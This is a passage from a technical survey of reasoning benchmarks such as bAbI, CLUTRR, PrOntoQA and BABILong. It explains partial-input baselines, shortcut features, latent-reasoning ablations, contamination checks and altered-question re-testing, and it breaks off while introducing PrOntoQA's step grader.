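Kaushik and Lipton report that models given only the passage, without the question, passed 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, counting task 14, where the reported score is rounded to 50%. On tasks 3, 13, 16 and 20, these passage-only models matched or beat the model given both passage and question. Averaged over all 20 tasks, accuracy was 87% with both, 62% with only the passage and 35% with only the question.

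The figure of 14 tasks needs some care, because 50% is easier to reach by guessing on some tasks than on others. On task 18, where the answer is yes or no, a passage-only score of 53% is hardly better than guessing. On task 2, where the answer is one of six places, 86% is far better than guessing. The tasks where the passage-only model matched or beat the full model also differ. On task 13, both models reached 94%, so that score is no evidence that a model understood the question. On task 3, the full model scored 39% and the passage-only model scored 60%. The full model could have scored about 60% by ignoring the question, so its 39% is mainly a sign that its training went badly.

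Kaushik and Lipton recommend publishing these baselines with any new reading test and reporting them again with any claimed improvement. Otherwise, a new design that supposedly matches questions to passages better may just be better at classifying passages.

#### Adjusting a score for the baseline

A simple adjustment is to ask how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score the model has covered:

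share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

A model that scores 95% on a task with a partial-input baseline of 70% gains 25 of the 30 points available above the baseline, so its adjusted score is 83%. The table uses the higher of the two baselines for each task. The unadjusted score is 94% on both task 7 and task 11, but the adjusted scores are 60% and 79%.

The 83% is not the share of items that the model answered by reasoning. The model may have reasoned about every item, including those a shortcut would also have solved, or it may have used a shortcut that needs both the passage and the question, which neither baseline can detect. The PrOntoQA shortcut is an example, because a model needs the question to know where to start and the passage to count the mentions.

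The baseline also depends on the model that produced it. If a stronger network could get 80% from the passage alone, a score of 95% would close only 75% of the gap. Contamination can raise the score without affecting the baseline, and wrong labels lower the ceiling. If the ceiling is 96%, as on the CLUTRR items that Yang and colleagues checked, a model that scores 95% against a baseline of 70% has closed 25 of 26 points. With that baseline, the adjustment also turns a one-point error in the score into an error of more than three points in the adjusted figure.

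Partial-input baselines are less informative for a model that gets only a few solved examples in its prompt. These are rarely enough to learn the patterns in a generator's output, so the model may score low on partial inputs even when a shortcut exists.

#### Removing one fact at a time

A finer test for multi-hop questions is to remove one supporting fact at a time. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) describes a probe of this kind for questions that need two supporting facts. The model answers each question twice, once without each fact, and the probe keeps the answer that the model scores higher. If that answer is often right, a model can do well on the test without combining the two facts. bAbI suits this probe because its files list the supporting facts for every question.

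### SimpleLogic and the limits of balancing

Some shortcuts are spread across the whole item, so removing part of it won't isolate them. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied these in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) using SimpleLogic, a class of small logic problems written in a fixed template. An item gives facts (Alice is smart, Alice is cautious), rules (if Alice is smart and cautious, then Alice is sad) and a query (Alice is sad). The answer is true if the query follows from the facts and rules, and false otherwise.

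Each item uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings play no role. It has at least one fact and at most as many facts as adjectives. It also has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, each with one to three conditions. The number of steps needed, called the depth, ranges from 0 to 6.

The researchers trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to answer true or false directly. They first set its parameters by hand to prove that BERT can solve these problems. In this version, the first layer reads the text, and each later layer applies the rules once and adds whatever follows to the list of known facts. It solved every problem of up to ten steps. If a trained BERT fails, the cause is therefore what it learned, not a lack of capacity.

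#### Two ways of sampling the same problems

Drawing problems uniformly from the whole class would be useless, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

- **Rule-Priority** picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then works out which adjectives are true.
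- **Label-Priority** first decides at random which adjectives are true, and then picks facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

Either method can produce any problem in the class, but with different probabilities. The researchers generated 560,000 items with each method, 80,000 at each depth. They also trained BERT on a mixture of both sets and tested it on a variant of Label-Priority that tends to allow more alternative proofs.

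| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
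| Both | Label-Priority variant | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

BERT was nearly perfect on items sampled the same way as its training data, but often close to chance on items sampled another way. The rules of logic are the same however the items are sampled, so a model that had learned to apply them should have done equally well on both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned statistical features, which are properties of an item that correlate with its answer.

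#### Why more rules make "true" more likely

The simplest statistical feature is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable, so queries in items with many rules are more often true. Among Rule-Priority items with 80 rules, 92.7% of answers are "true". Extra facts have the same effect. Rules with more conditions have the opposite effect, because all the conditions must hold before the rule applies. These correlations follow from logic, so almost any generator will produce them unless someone deliberately removes them.

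The researchers built a balanced version of the Rule-Priority data to test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict answers. In this version, "true" and "false" were about equally common for each number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, BERT trained on ordinary Rule-Priority data scored 95.5% on ordinary items and 88.3% on balanced ones. Training on balanced data raised BERT's depth-6 score on Label-Priority from 57.3% to 68.1%.

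Balancing works by generating too many items and discarding the surplus. If a share *p* of the items with some feature are true, keeping the same number of them with half true and half false requires generating 1 / (2(1 − *p*)) times as many. The cost rises quickly when several features combine:

| Rule-Priority items with | Share that are true | Items to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | about 5.5 times as many |
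| and an average of about 2.7 conditions per rule | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | about 56 times as many |

The averages in the second row count each fact as a rule with one condition. These figures are minimums, because other combinations may be more lopsided. Balancing the number of rules alone took ten times the usual amount of generation, and going up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times as much. Many other features may be too complicated for anyone to think of. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to remove them all.

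#### Objections and later evidence

The argument that balancing takes exponential work applies to only one way of doing it. A generator could instead produce items in pairs, changing one rule so that the answer flips while the numbers of facts, rules and conditions stay the same. That would balance all three features at once with twice the work. It wouldn't remove features nobody has thought of, so the broader worry remains.

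The experiments also don't establish that statistical features explain the whole failure. Balancing the number of rules recovered about 11 of the 38 points that BERT lost at depth 6. Other features may account for the rest, or BERT may have learned a procedure that works for short proofs but fails on long ones. BERT scored 99.3% at depth 2 on the unfamiliar sample, which fits the second explanation quite well. Saying that BERT "has not learned to reason" is too sweeping, because it transfers almost perfectly at depth 2, though hardly at all at depth 6.

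BERT is also small by current standards, and it answered without writing out its steps. Saparov and He tested much larger models that wrote out their steps after seeing eight examples, far too few to learn the statistics of a generator. They concluded that the largest models could generally reason but had trouble choosing among several valid steps. This weakness is different from BERT's, but the result doesn't show that a large model trained on half a million items would avoid relying on statistical features.

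### Models that reason in hidden states

Since late 2024, researchers have used PrOntoQA to test models that don't write their reasoning steps as text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called Coconut. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word and takes that word as its next input. Coconut skips the word and uses the internal state, a long list of numbers, as the next input. Training starts with written steps and replaces them with hidden steps one stage at a time.

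Hao and colleagues also introduced ProsQA, a harder benchmark similar to PrOntoQA. Its items use the same kind of invented categories but have more dead-end branches, and its questions take the form "Is Eva a boompus or a gerpus?" They argued that a hidden step can hold several possible next steps at once, which would let the model explore many branches in parallel. Their results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, include controls relevant to this claim.

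| Training and method of answering | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without staged training | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Staged training, no hidden steps | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Staged training, pause markers instead of hidden steps | 100.0% | 96.6% |

PrOntoQA is saturated for models that train on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got 99.8% from a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on answers. On ProsQA, Coconut beats written reasoning steps by almost 20 points, but a model with the same staged training and no hidden steps achieves nearly all of that gain. Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut, remarked that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on these two tests.

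#### Taking the hidden steps away

Several groups have since removed or corrupted the hidden steps of trained models. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) removed the steps. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) added random noise much larger than the hidden states. The first three rows below come from the removal experiments and the others from the noise experiments. All the experiments used ProsQA.

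| Model | Intact | After removal or noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, Coconut | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Two-layer model trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 1B, Coconut | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama 1B, CoLaR | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama 1B, written steps | 90.6% | 0.4% |

The hidden steps made almost no difference for the Coconut models that started from an existing language model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that GPT-2 favoured the final answer from the first hidden step onwards, instead of moving through the intermediate categories. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got similar results when they cut hidden reasoning short on PrOntoQA and ProsQA, whereas models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of them. They then trained models to answer either directly or with hidden steps, so that both modes had the same training data. Coconut's advantage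 over direct answers disappeared, and the advantage of CODI, a similar method, shrank to at most 0.4 points.

CoLaR and the small models trained from scratch were exceptions because they depended on their hidden steps. CoLaR trains its hidden states to match compressed versions of the written steps, and Cui and colleagues suggest that this stricter training leaves less room for shortcuts. The small models' 13.8% probably overstates this dependence, since they had learned to name the category reached after each number of hidden steps and may have named an early one. The 0.4% for written steps needs similar caution. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so the noise must have disrupted the model's ability to give an answer at all, not only its reasoning.

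In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models on PrOntoQA and then swapped hidden steps between MMLU questions. Accuracy hardly changed for Llama 3 8B (60.9% before, 61.0% after), while swapping written steps lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. Because the questions were not from PrOntoQA, the result is about Coconut and not about shortcuts in PrOntoQA.

However, *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that categories further along the chain in ProsQA tend to gain support at later hidden steps, with a correlation of 0.83. Some models may therefore make something like step-by-step progress, but this doesn't necessarily improve their answers. Once the right answer had taken the lead, later steps made corrections and reversals at nearly equal rates, 16.1% and 15.6%.

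#### Is it a shortcut?

A model that answers without its hidden steps isn't necessarily exploiting a pattern in the data, though researchers in this field often call this a shortcut. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, the model might be doing the whole search while it reads the question. The hand-built BERT could carry out ten deductions in a single pass through its layers, and GPT-2 has as many layers.

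The most-mentioned-category rule is a shortcut in the stricter sense, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe showed only that it works on PrOntoQA, not that any model uses it. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing a model using a shortcut. On a related task of finding paths through a graph, the model learned to copy one of the candidate answers in the question and then stopped improving. It improved again when the researchers hid the candidates in some of the training examples. A direct test for PrOntoQA would be to generate items in which the most-mentioned category leads to a dead end. A model that relies on counting would fail on these items, while one that searches would not.

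## Re-testing on regenerated and altered questions

An assessor can re-test a model by keeping the task, changing the questions and checking whether the score drops. For example, the new questions could be PrOntoQA items in which the most-mentioned category leads to a dead end. Re-testing takes little work when a generator supplies both the questions and the answers.

### Changing one thing at a time

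The first run should change only the seed. In each later run, the assessor changes one property and returns the others to their original settings. If names and chain length changed together, nobody could tell which caused a drop.

| What changes | Example | What a drop may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | New bAbI stories from the same settings | The model remembers published items, or the new items are harder |
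| Names | Mary becomes Priya | The model has learned associations with particular names |
| Wording | "Mary moved to the office" becomes "Mary is in the office now" | The model recognises phrases it has practised |
| Chain length | CLUTRR stories with eight facts instead of three | Errors build up, or the model's method works only for short chains |
| Irrelevant facts | Sentences about people outside the family | The model has trouble picking out what matters |
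| Combination of skills | Pronouns and object tracking in one question | The model learned each skill only in the setting of its own task |
| Kind of inference rule | Proof by contradiction instead of *modus ponens* | The model can apply only the rules it has practised |

The last column gives likely explanations, but most drops have other possible ones. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the correct negation of a logical formula. The names in the formulas were single letters, words about films or random 20-character strings. On the most deeply nested formulas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80% with letters and 62% with random strings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both. Some models shortened the long strings to single letters in their working and then made copying mistakes. A drop after renaming can therefore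 come from names that are hard to copy rather than from memorization.

A reasoning model may also fail to answer because it writes long working first and reaches the length limit that assessors usually set. *PBEBench* (2025) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on CLUTRR and separately counted the items on which they reached the limit without answering. Longer chains and extra facts tend to lengthen the working, so an assessor who skips this count may mistake failures caused by a tight limit for bad reasoning.

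If only the names or the wording change, each new item corresponds to an original, and the assessor can count how many answers changed. This is more informative than comparing total scores, which can match even when the model changed many of its answers. Mohsenvand used a similar check on sorting and route-finding tasks, changing the numbers in ways that keep the correct answer the same and counting how many of the model's answers changed.

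### What a gap of 4.5 points means

Suppose a model gets 98.5% on 1,000 published items and 94.0% on 1,000 items that the assessor has just generated with the same settings. The uncertainty of the gap is

√(0.985 × 0.015 / 1,000 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0084

or 0.84 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 6.2 points around the gap of 4.5. The luck of the draw is therefore an unlikely explanation.

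The formula treats items as independent, but bAbI questions are not. In task 1, five questions share each story. In the worst case, a model would get all five right or all five wrong, so 1,000 questions would carry only as much information as 200. The interval would then run from about 0.8 to 8.2 points.

Even a gap that is certainly real doesn't prove contamination, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. A model that has memorised nothing, but solves every short item and 85% of the long ones, would score 98.5% on a set with 10% long items and 94.0% on a set with 40%, the same gap as in the example. The public bAbI code can't reproduce the official dataset, so small differences in the mix of short and long items are quite possible. Faulty labels can also affect scores. Yang and colleagues' system gained 28.5 points when they switched to items from CLUTRR's corrected code.

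To match the difficulty, the assessor can group the questions in both sets by number of hops, story length and correct answer, and compare scores within each group. Generating several new sets with different seeds shows how much the score varies from the seed alone.

A more direct check is to test a model known to be clean, such as one whose training data is open and contains no trace of the benchmark. If it scores 97% on the published items and 93% on the new ones, the new items are probably harder, and only half a point of the first model's 4.5-point gap remains unexplained, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the clean model scores 97% on both sets, the full 4.5 points remain unexplained, with an interval of about 2.3 to 6.7, and memory of the published items is a much better explanation. The clean model should be about as capable as the first, because a much weaker model might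 find both sets hard for reasons that don't affect the stronger one.

Equal scores don't clear a model that trained on the same generator's output, which is why the later rows of the table are needed.

### New combinations of old skills

For Dyna-bAbI, Tamari and colleagues trained models on the official data for several bAbI tasks, then tested them on questions that required the skills from those tasks in new combinations. Task 11, for instance, has pronouns only in sentences about people moving, and task 2 has people picking things up but no pronouns. A mixed example might give the story "Mary went to the garden. Then she picked up the milk" and ask where the milk is.

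The researchers did this with two, seven and twelve tasks. EntNet and STM are networks designed for problems like bAbI, and BiDAF is a general question-answering network. RoBERTa and T5 had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text.

| Model | Two tasks: original | Two: mixed | Seven tasks: original | Seven: mixed | Twelve tasks: original | Twelve: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntNet | 99.0% | 72.0% | 96.8% | 22.2% | 96.2% | 32.0% |
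| STM | 99.9% | 67.6% | 99.4% | 26.7% | 99.3% | 35.7% |
| BiDAF | 100% | 97.2% | 99.98% | 30.5% | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 100% | 98.7% | 99.98% | 57.7% | – | – |
| T5 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.8% | 62.7% | 99.5% | 67.4% |

On the seven original tasks, the five models are within about three points of one another. On the mixed questions, 40 points separate T5 from EntNet. STM held the record on bAbI at the time, and its special design did not help it here. (The mixed test also ranks models much more like a benchmark of human-written questions does.)

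#### The data or the models?

The original data is partly at fault. Two of the twelve tasks have people giving things to each other, but neither asks where those people are. The mixed test may require a model to infer that the giver and the receiver are in the same place, which a network trained only on bAbI had little chance to learn.

Tamari and colleagues tried two remedies on T5. They first added every possible question about a person's or object's location to the original stories. Then they generated new stories in which the number of supporting facts varied much more evenly, while reserving some combinations for the test.

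| T5's training data | Seven tasks: questions | Score on mixed test | Twelve tasks: questions | Score on mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63,000 | 62.7% | 108,000 | 67.4% |
| Original plus location questions | 190,158 | 71.6% | 368,831 | 72.2% |
| More varied stories | 17,000 | 95.8% | 24,772 | 84.8% |

With about a quarter of the original number of questions, the same T5 network gained 33 points on the seven-task mix. T5 could therefore learn the combinations, but had not learned them from the original data. A score of 99.8% on the original test could not reveal this failure because that test leaves out the same combinations as the training data.

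The varied stories also resembled the mixed test in requiring longer chains of facts. A question in the seven original tasks needs about 1.7 supporting facts on average, and a mixed question needs 2.5, so some of the gain probably came from practice with longer chains. Chain length can't be the only factor, because after training on the original stories plus location questions, T5 answered 99.8% of the original one-fact questions but only 89.8% of the mixed one-fact questions.

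The models also account for some of the failures. T5, RoBERTa and the other networks were trained on the same seven tasks, but the two pretrained on ordinary text did far better. Even with varied training, T5 correctly answered only 81.2% of the twelve-task questions with three or more supporting facts, compared with 99.0% of those with one. It often answered questions like "Where is Mary?" correctly but failed on the same question in the form "Is Mary in the kitchen?" On some yes-or-no questions about people who were in one of two places, it scored close to zero, far worse than guessing, probably because it had learned a rule that doesn't apply to them.

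After varied training, T5 scored 78.4% on original questions with three or more facts, compared with 93.4% after training on the original stories plus location questions. The original stories can be very long, and the varied ones were short. Choosing a model by the official bAbI score alone would have meant choosing the one that was worse at combining skills.

These models are small by current standards, and a current one may well handle the mixed questions without any bAbI training. Tests of a related skill suggest that some of the best models in early 2025 still had trouble keeping track of who has what. Malek and colleagues generated word problems in which people eat, give away or swap apples. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each solved 55% of the deepest problems, even though one correct answer in five attempts counted as a solution. This figure is rough because there were only 20 problems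 per setting.

### Longer chains and extra facts in CLUTRR

In the original CLUTRR experiments, every model that Sinha and colleagues tested got worse as the chains grew beyond the two to four facts it had trained on. The recurrent networks that Li and Minervini trained on graphs declined much less. Current language models, which read the stories without training on CLUTRR, still get steadily worse as the chains grow.

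Chen and Ma ran their models in two ways. In one, the model read the story and reasoned its way to the answer. In the other, it only listed the facts in the story, and a program combined them using a table of kinship rules.

| Facts in the chain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 and program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 89.2% | 92.9% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
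| 4–5 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| 6–7 | 68.2% | 71.8% | 64.9% | 71.3% |
| 8–10 | 59.9% | 69.5% | 56.9% | 66.8% |

GPT-5.4 alone loses 29 points between the shortest and longest chains. With the program, which applies the rules without error at any length, it still loses 23. Errors in chaining relationships therefore can't explain most of the decline. The model may misread one of the many sentences, leave out a link or attach it to the wrong person, and a single mistake can break the whole chain. Such mistakes lead to a wrong answer more often with the program than when the model works alone, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much of the decline comes from misreading.

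The labels may also become less reliable as chains get longer, because each added link is another place where a real family could differ from CLUTRR's conventions. To measure the effect of chain length alone, an assessor would have to remove the ambiguous items at every length.

Length need not be an obstacle in principle. Mohsenvand generated lists of family statements, such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and asked yes-or-no questions about whether one person was an ancestor of another. With 1,000 statements, a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 44%, no better than guessing. The same model combined with Mohsenvand's pair layer answered every question correctly. The layer had trained on at most 16 statements, and two of the eight wordings in the test were new to it.

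#### When extra facts help

In the original experiments, adding irrelevant facts sometimes made a question easier, although it should make it harder. Sinha and colleagues trained models on stories of two or three facts, all of them necessary, and then tested them on stories with each kind of extra fact. The graph network in the last row received the family graph, and the other models received the text.

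| Model | No extra facts | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 58% | 76% | 70% | 49% |
| MAC, a network for multi-step reasoning | 63% | 71% | 69% | 59% |
| BERT | 37% | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| BERT with a recurrent layer | 67% | 66% | 55% | 50% |
| Graph network | 100% | 24% | 51% | 80% |

The recurrent network gained 18 points from supporting facts. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the extra sentences revealed people's genders. A sentence that calls Robin someone's daughter rules out "brother" as an answer. If a score rises after a change that should have made the test harder, the assessor should look for a clue of this kind.

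The graph network's score dropped from 100% to 24% because supporting facts create loops in the graph, and its training graphs had none. After training on stories with supporting facts, it scored 98% on them. T5 could similarly answer the mixed bAbI questions once its training data covered them.

Extra sentences still cause trouble for later models. When Malek and colleagues added 60 irrelevant sentences to their apple problems, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 75% to 50% with one irrelevant person in the story, and from 55% to 35% with six. o1 lost 5 and 10 points, but with only 20 problems, these drops are too small to mean much. *PBEBench* found that open models trained to reason at length generally did better than other open models on CLUTRR itself with all the kinds of extra fact.

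### Deeper proofs and other rules

PrOntoQA uses only *modus ponens*, so a perfect score is compatible with being unable to apply any other rule. In 2023, Saparov and colleagues released an extension, PrOntoQA-OOD, to test this. As *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) describes it, the extension has six rules and can combine several of them in one proof. Besides *modus ponens*, the rules are:

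- joining two statements with "and";
- taking one statement out of an "and";
- adding an alternative with "or";
- proof by cases, which shows that a conclusion follows from each alternative;
- proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of the conclusion and derives something impossible.

An assessor can put solved examples of some deduction rules in the prompt and then ask a question that needs a different rule. Proof by cases and proof by contradiction are harder tests because they start from an assumption that the passage doesn't state, while *modus ponens* only draws conclusions from given facts.

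*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a program that checks each step of a proof, then tested it on a different benchmark, FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. Some of these problems require rules absent from the training. On one measure of valid steps, the trained model scored 81.6% for familiar rules and 86.2% for unfamiliar ones, compared with 63.2% for the unfamiliar ones before training. The skill seems to have carried over, but the model chose when to use each rule and may have tried the unfamiliar ones mostly where they were easy.

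Lengthening the proofs makes a harder test. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) extended PrOntoQA to greater proof depths in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to choose the next step in proofs about invented categories, gradually increasing the difficulty. It then scored 57.1% on the extended PrOntoQA, compared with 52.0% for an equivalent model trained without the gradual increase and 50% for guessing. Models trained on PrOntoQA itself score almost 100% at the usual depths, so a saturated suite can become very hard again with longer proofs, at least for a small model.

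Huang and colleagues also distinguish the length of a proof from its *lookahead*, the number of steps a solver must search ahead to tell which next step is right. A chain of 50 categories without branches has a lookahead of one, because it offers no choices. An assessor who lengthens PrOntoQA chains should therefore lengthen the dead-end branches too, or the questions will get longer without requiring more search.

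#### Separating depth from length of text

The best evidence on the strongest models of 2026 comes from problems in Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) generated 2,400 problems with depths from 0 to 22. Half of the queries follow from the rules. GPT-5.5 did well up to depth 16 but dropped to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 performed similarly until depth 12 but was close to chance at depth 22. Most of the other six models were near chance beyond depth 10.

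Depth 10 here is much harder than ten hops in PrOntoQA. Depth measures only the longest branch of the proof, but a rule can have several conditions that each need their own proof. Depth-22 problems have a median length of 62,000 tokens, and every rule and fact in them is necessary. The low scores could therefore come from the length of the text rather than the depth of the proof. The two are almost perfectly correlated in the original problems, so a statistical analysis of those scores can't separate their effects.

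To separate the effect of question depth from that of text length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 texts of the same typical length and asked questions of different depths about each. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models.

| Depth | Text that grows with depth | Accuracy | Text of fixed length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 tokens | 99.1% | 2,604 tokens | 85.5% |
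| 4 | 351 tokens | 97.8% | 2,604 tokens | 77.3% |
| 8 | 1,329 tokens | 84.3% | 2,604 tokens | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 tokens | 69.8% | 2,604 tokens | 68.3% |

At depth 0, where the models only have to look up a fact, their scores fall by about 14 points in the longer text. Going from depth 0 to depth 10 in that text lowers scores by another 17 points, so length and depth matter about equally. The two losses together roughly match the 29 points that the models lose when depth and length increase together. A CLUTRR or PrOntoQA test on longer chains needs the same control for text length.

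A model can also score near 50% by giving the same answer to nearly every question, which the overall score can't distinguish from random guessing. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly rejected 91 of the 100 queries that don't follow, but also rejected at least 97 of the 100 that do. Two of the Qwen models often reached the output limit before answering, even at depth 10, and a larger limit might have raised their scores. Stronger models have since appeared and may stay accurate at greater depths.

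### bAbI stories hidden in books

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the bAbI questions but scatters the sentences of each story, in order, through irrelevant text from a book. A story about Mary and the milk can then span from a few thousand to several million tokens.

Kuratov and colleagues tested 34 language models and counted 85% as a satisfactory score. On questions with one supporting fact, most models were satisfactory only up to about 4,000 tokens, though GPT-4 was satisfactory up to 16,000 and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64,000. With two supporting facts, no model reached 85% once there was any background text. The researchers concluded that popular models effectively used only 10–20% of the text they could accept.

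A model can score low on BABILong because it struggles with the questions themselves, even without the book text added around them. Without any background text, the median score was 99% on questions with one supporting fact, 64% with two and 38% with three. A model that scores 38% on three-fact questions inside a book may therefore have lost nothing from the added text. The book's effect is the difference between the same model's scores on the same questions with and without it.

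High scores on BABILong also need careful interpretation. The sentences of a bAbI story are short, alike and very different from the prose of a novel, so a model that has learned what they look like can pick them out and ignore the rest. Kuratov and colleagues fine-tuned networks based on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters and an added memory, on 10,000 examples per task. The networks trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens but still did well at 10 million, far more than GPT-4 could handle. They had learned to do BABILong, a much narrower skill than reading a long book.

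Kuratov and colleagues describe generated benchmarks such as bAbI and BABILong as immune to test data leaking into training data. But their own results with fine-tuned networks show how much a model can gain from training on other items of the same kind, so generating new items protects only against memorised answers.

Results from 2024 models don't show how well current models do. AIMS's *BABILong*, an entry in a Stanford lab's database of benchmark results, now marks the suite as saturated and includes answers from 83 models. This single label covers tasks and text lengths of very different difficulty, so it doesn't establish that models have reached the ceiling at every length. It does suggest that placing the questions inside a book kept bAbI useful for only a few more years.

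### Famous puzzles made easy

Most alterations keep a question as hard as it was or make it harder. Malek and colleagues instead collected 97 well-known puzzles and made them easier, changing a few words in each so that the answer became obvious.

In one puzzle, the task is to decide whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island can all end up the same colour, if two of different colours both turn into the third colour when they meet. They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. The simplified version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

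Sixty-four of the simplified puzzles also have a version with a new setting, such as football fans who change teams when they meet. The logic is just as easy, but the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle.

| Model | All 97: original | All 97: simplified | 64 puzzles: original | 64: simplified | 64: simplified, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
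| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All the models did worse on the simplified versions of the 97 puzzles. The new setting is a control for whether the models could do the easy reasoning. If they couldn't, they would have failed there too, but all nine models tested there did better, by 5 to 19 points. The individual gains are uncertain, since a score on 64 puzzles has a margin of error of around 12 points, but gains in all nine models are unlikely to be due to chance.

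The written solutions also suggest that the models relied on memory. Human readers found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the simplified versions. In 22 of these, o1 more or less repeated the original solution and got the answer wrong. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, the figures were 80 and 40.

A more charitable explanation is that a model that recognises a famous puzzle with one number changed might treat the change as a misprint and answer the original question. The new setting would prevent this too, so the scores can't distinguish it from blind recall. Asking the model to restate the numbers before answering might distinguish them. In either case, the model's answer depends on a puzzle it has seen before instead of the one it was given.

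Later models in the study did much better than earlier ones. On the simplified puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 19.6%, o1 scored 59.8% and o3 scored 74.2%, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.9%. On the 64-puzzle subset, o3 showed no drop. If the trend has continued, the strongest models of 2026 should make few of these mistakes. But the simplified puzzles have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, and a fair test would need newly altered puzzles.

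## Checking the reasoning steps as well as the answer

Guessing gets about half of PrOntoQA's true-or-false questions right, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model followed the chain of categories. Suppose a model works out a share *p* of the items and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*) / 2

At 80% accuracy, one correct answer in four is a lucky guess, and at 60% accuracy, two in three are. We can correct the total for guessing, but we can't tell from the answers alone which items the model solved. *Steamroller Problems* (2024), an evaluation of language models on PrOntoQA, mentions contamination and general knowledge as other ways a model can answer correctly without reasoning.

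A model can also write out an argument that doesn't work and still give the right answer. Here is an invented item in the style of PrOntoQA:

> Every lempus is a grimpus. Every grimpus is shy. Every grimpus is a sterpus. No sterpus is loud. Every sterpus is a brimpus. Every vumpus is loud. Sam is a lempus. True or false: Sam is loud.

The answer is "false", because Sam is a grimpus, therefore a sterpus, and therefore not loud. Now suppose a model writes this:

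> Sam is a lempus. Every lempus is a grimpus. Sam is a grimpus. Every grimpus is a dumpus. Sam is a dumpus. No dumpus is loud. Sam is not loud. False.

The passage never mentions dumpuses. The model made up both rules about them, and if it had made up "Every dumpus is loud" instead, it would have given the wrong answer. Someone who checks only the final answer would still give it full marks.

### Turning sentences back into logic

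Saparov and He designed PrOntoQA so that a program could catch errors like this. Their grader works in three stages:

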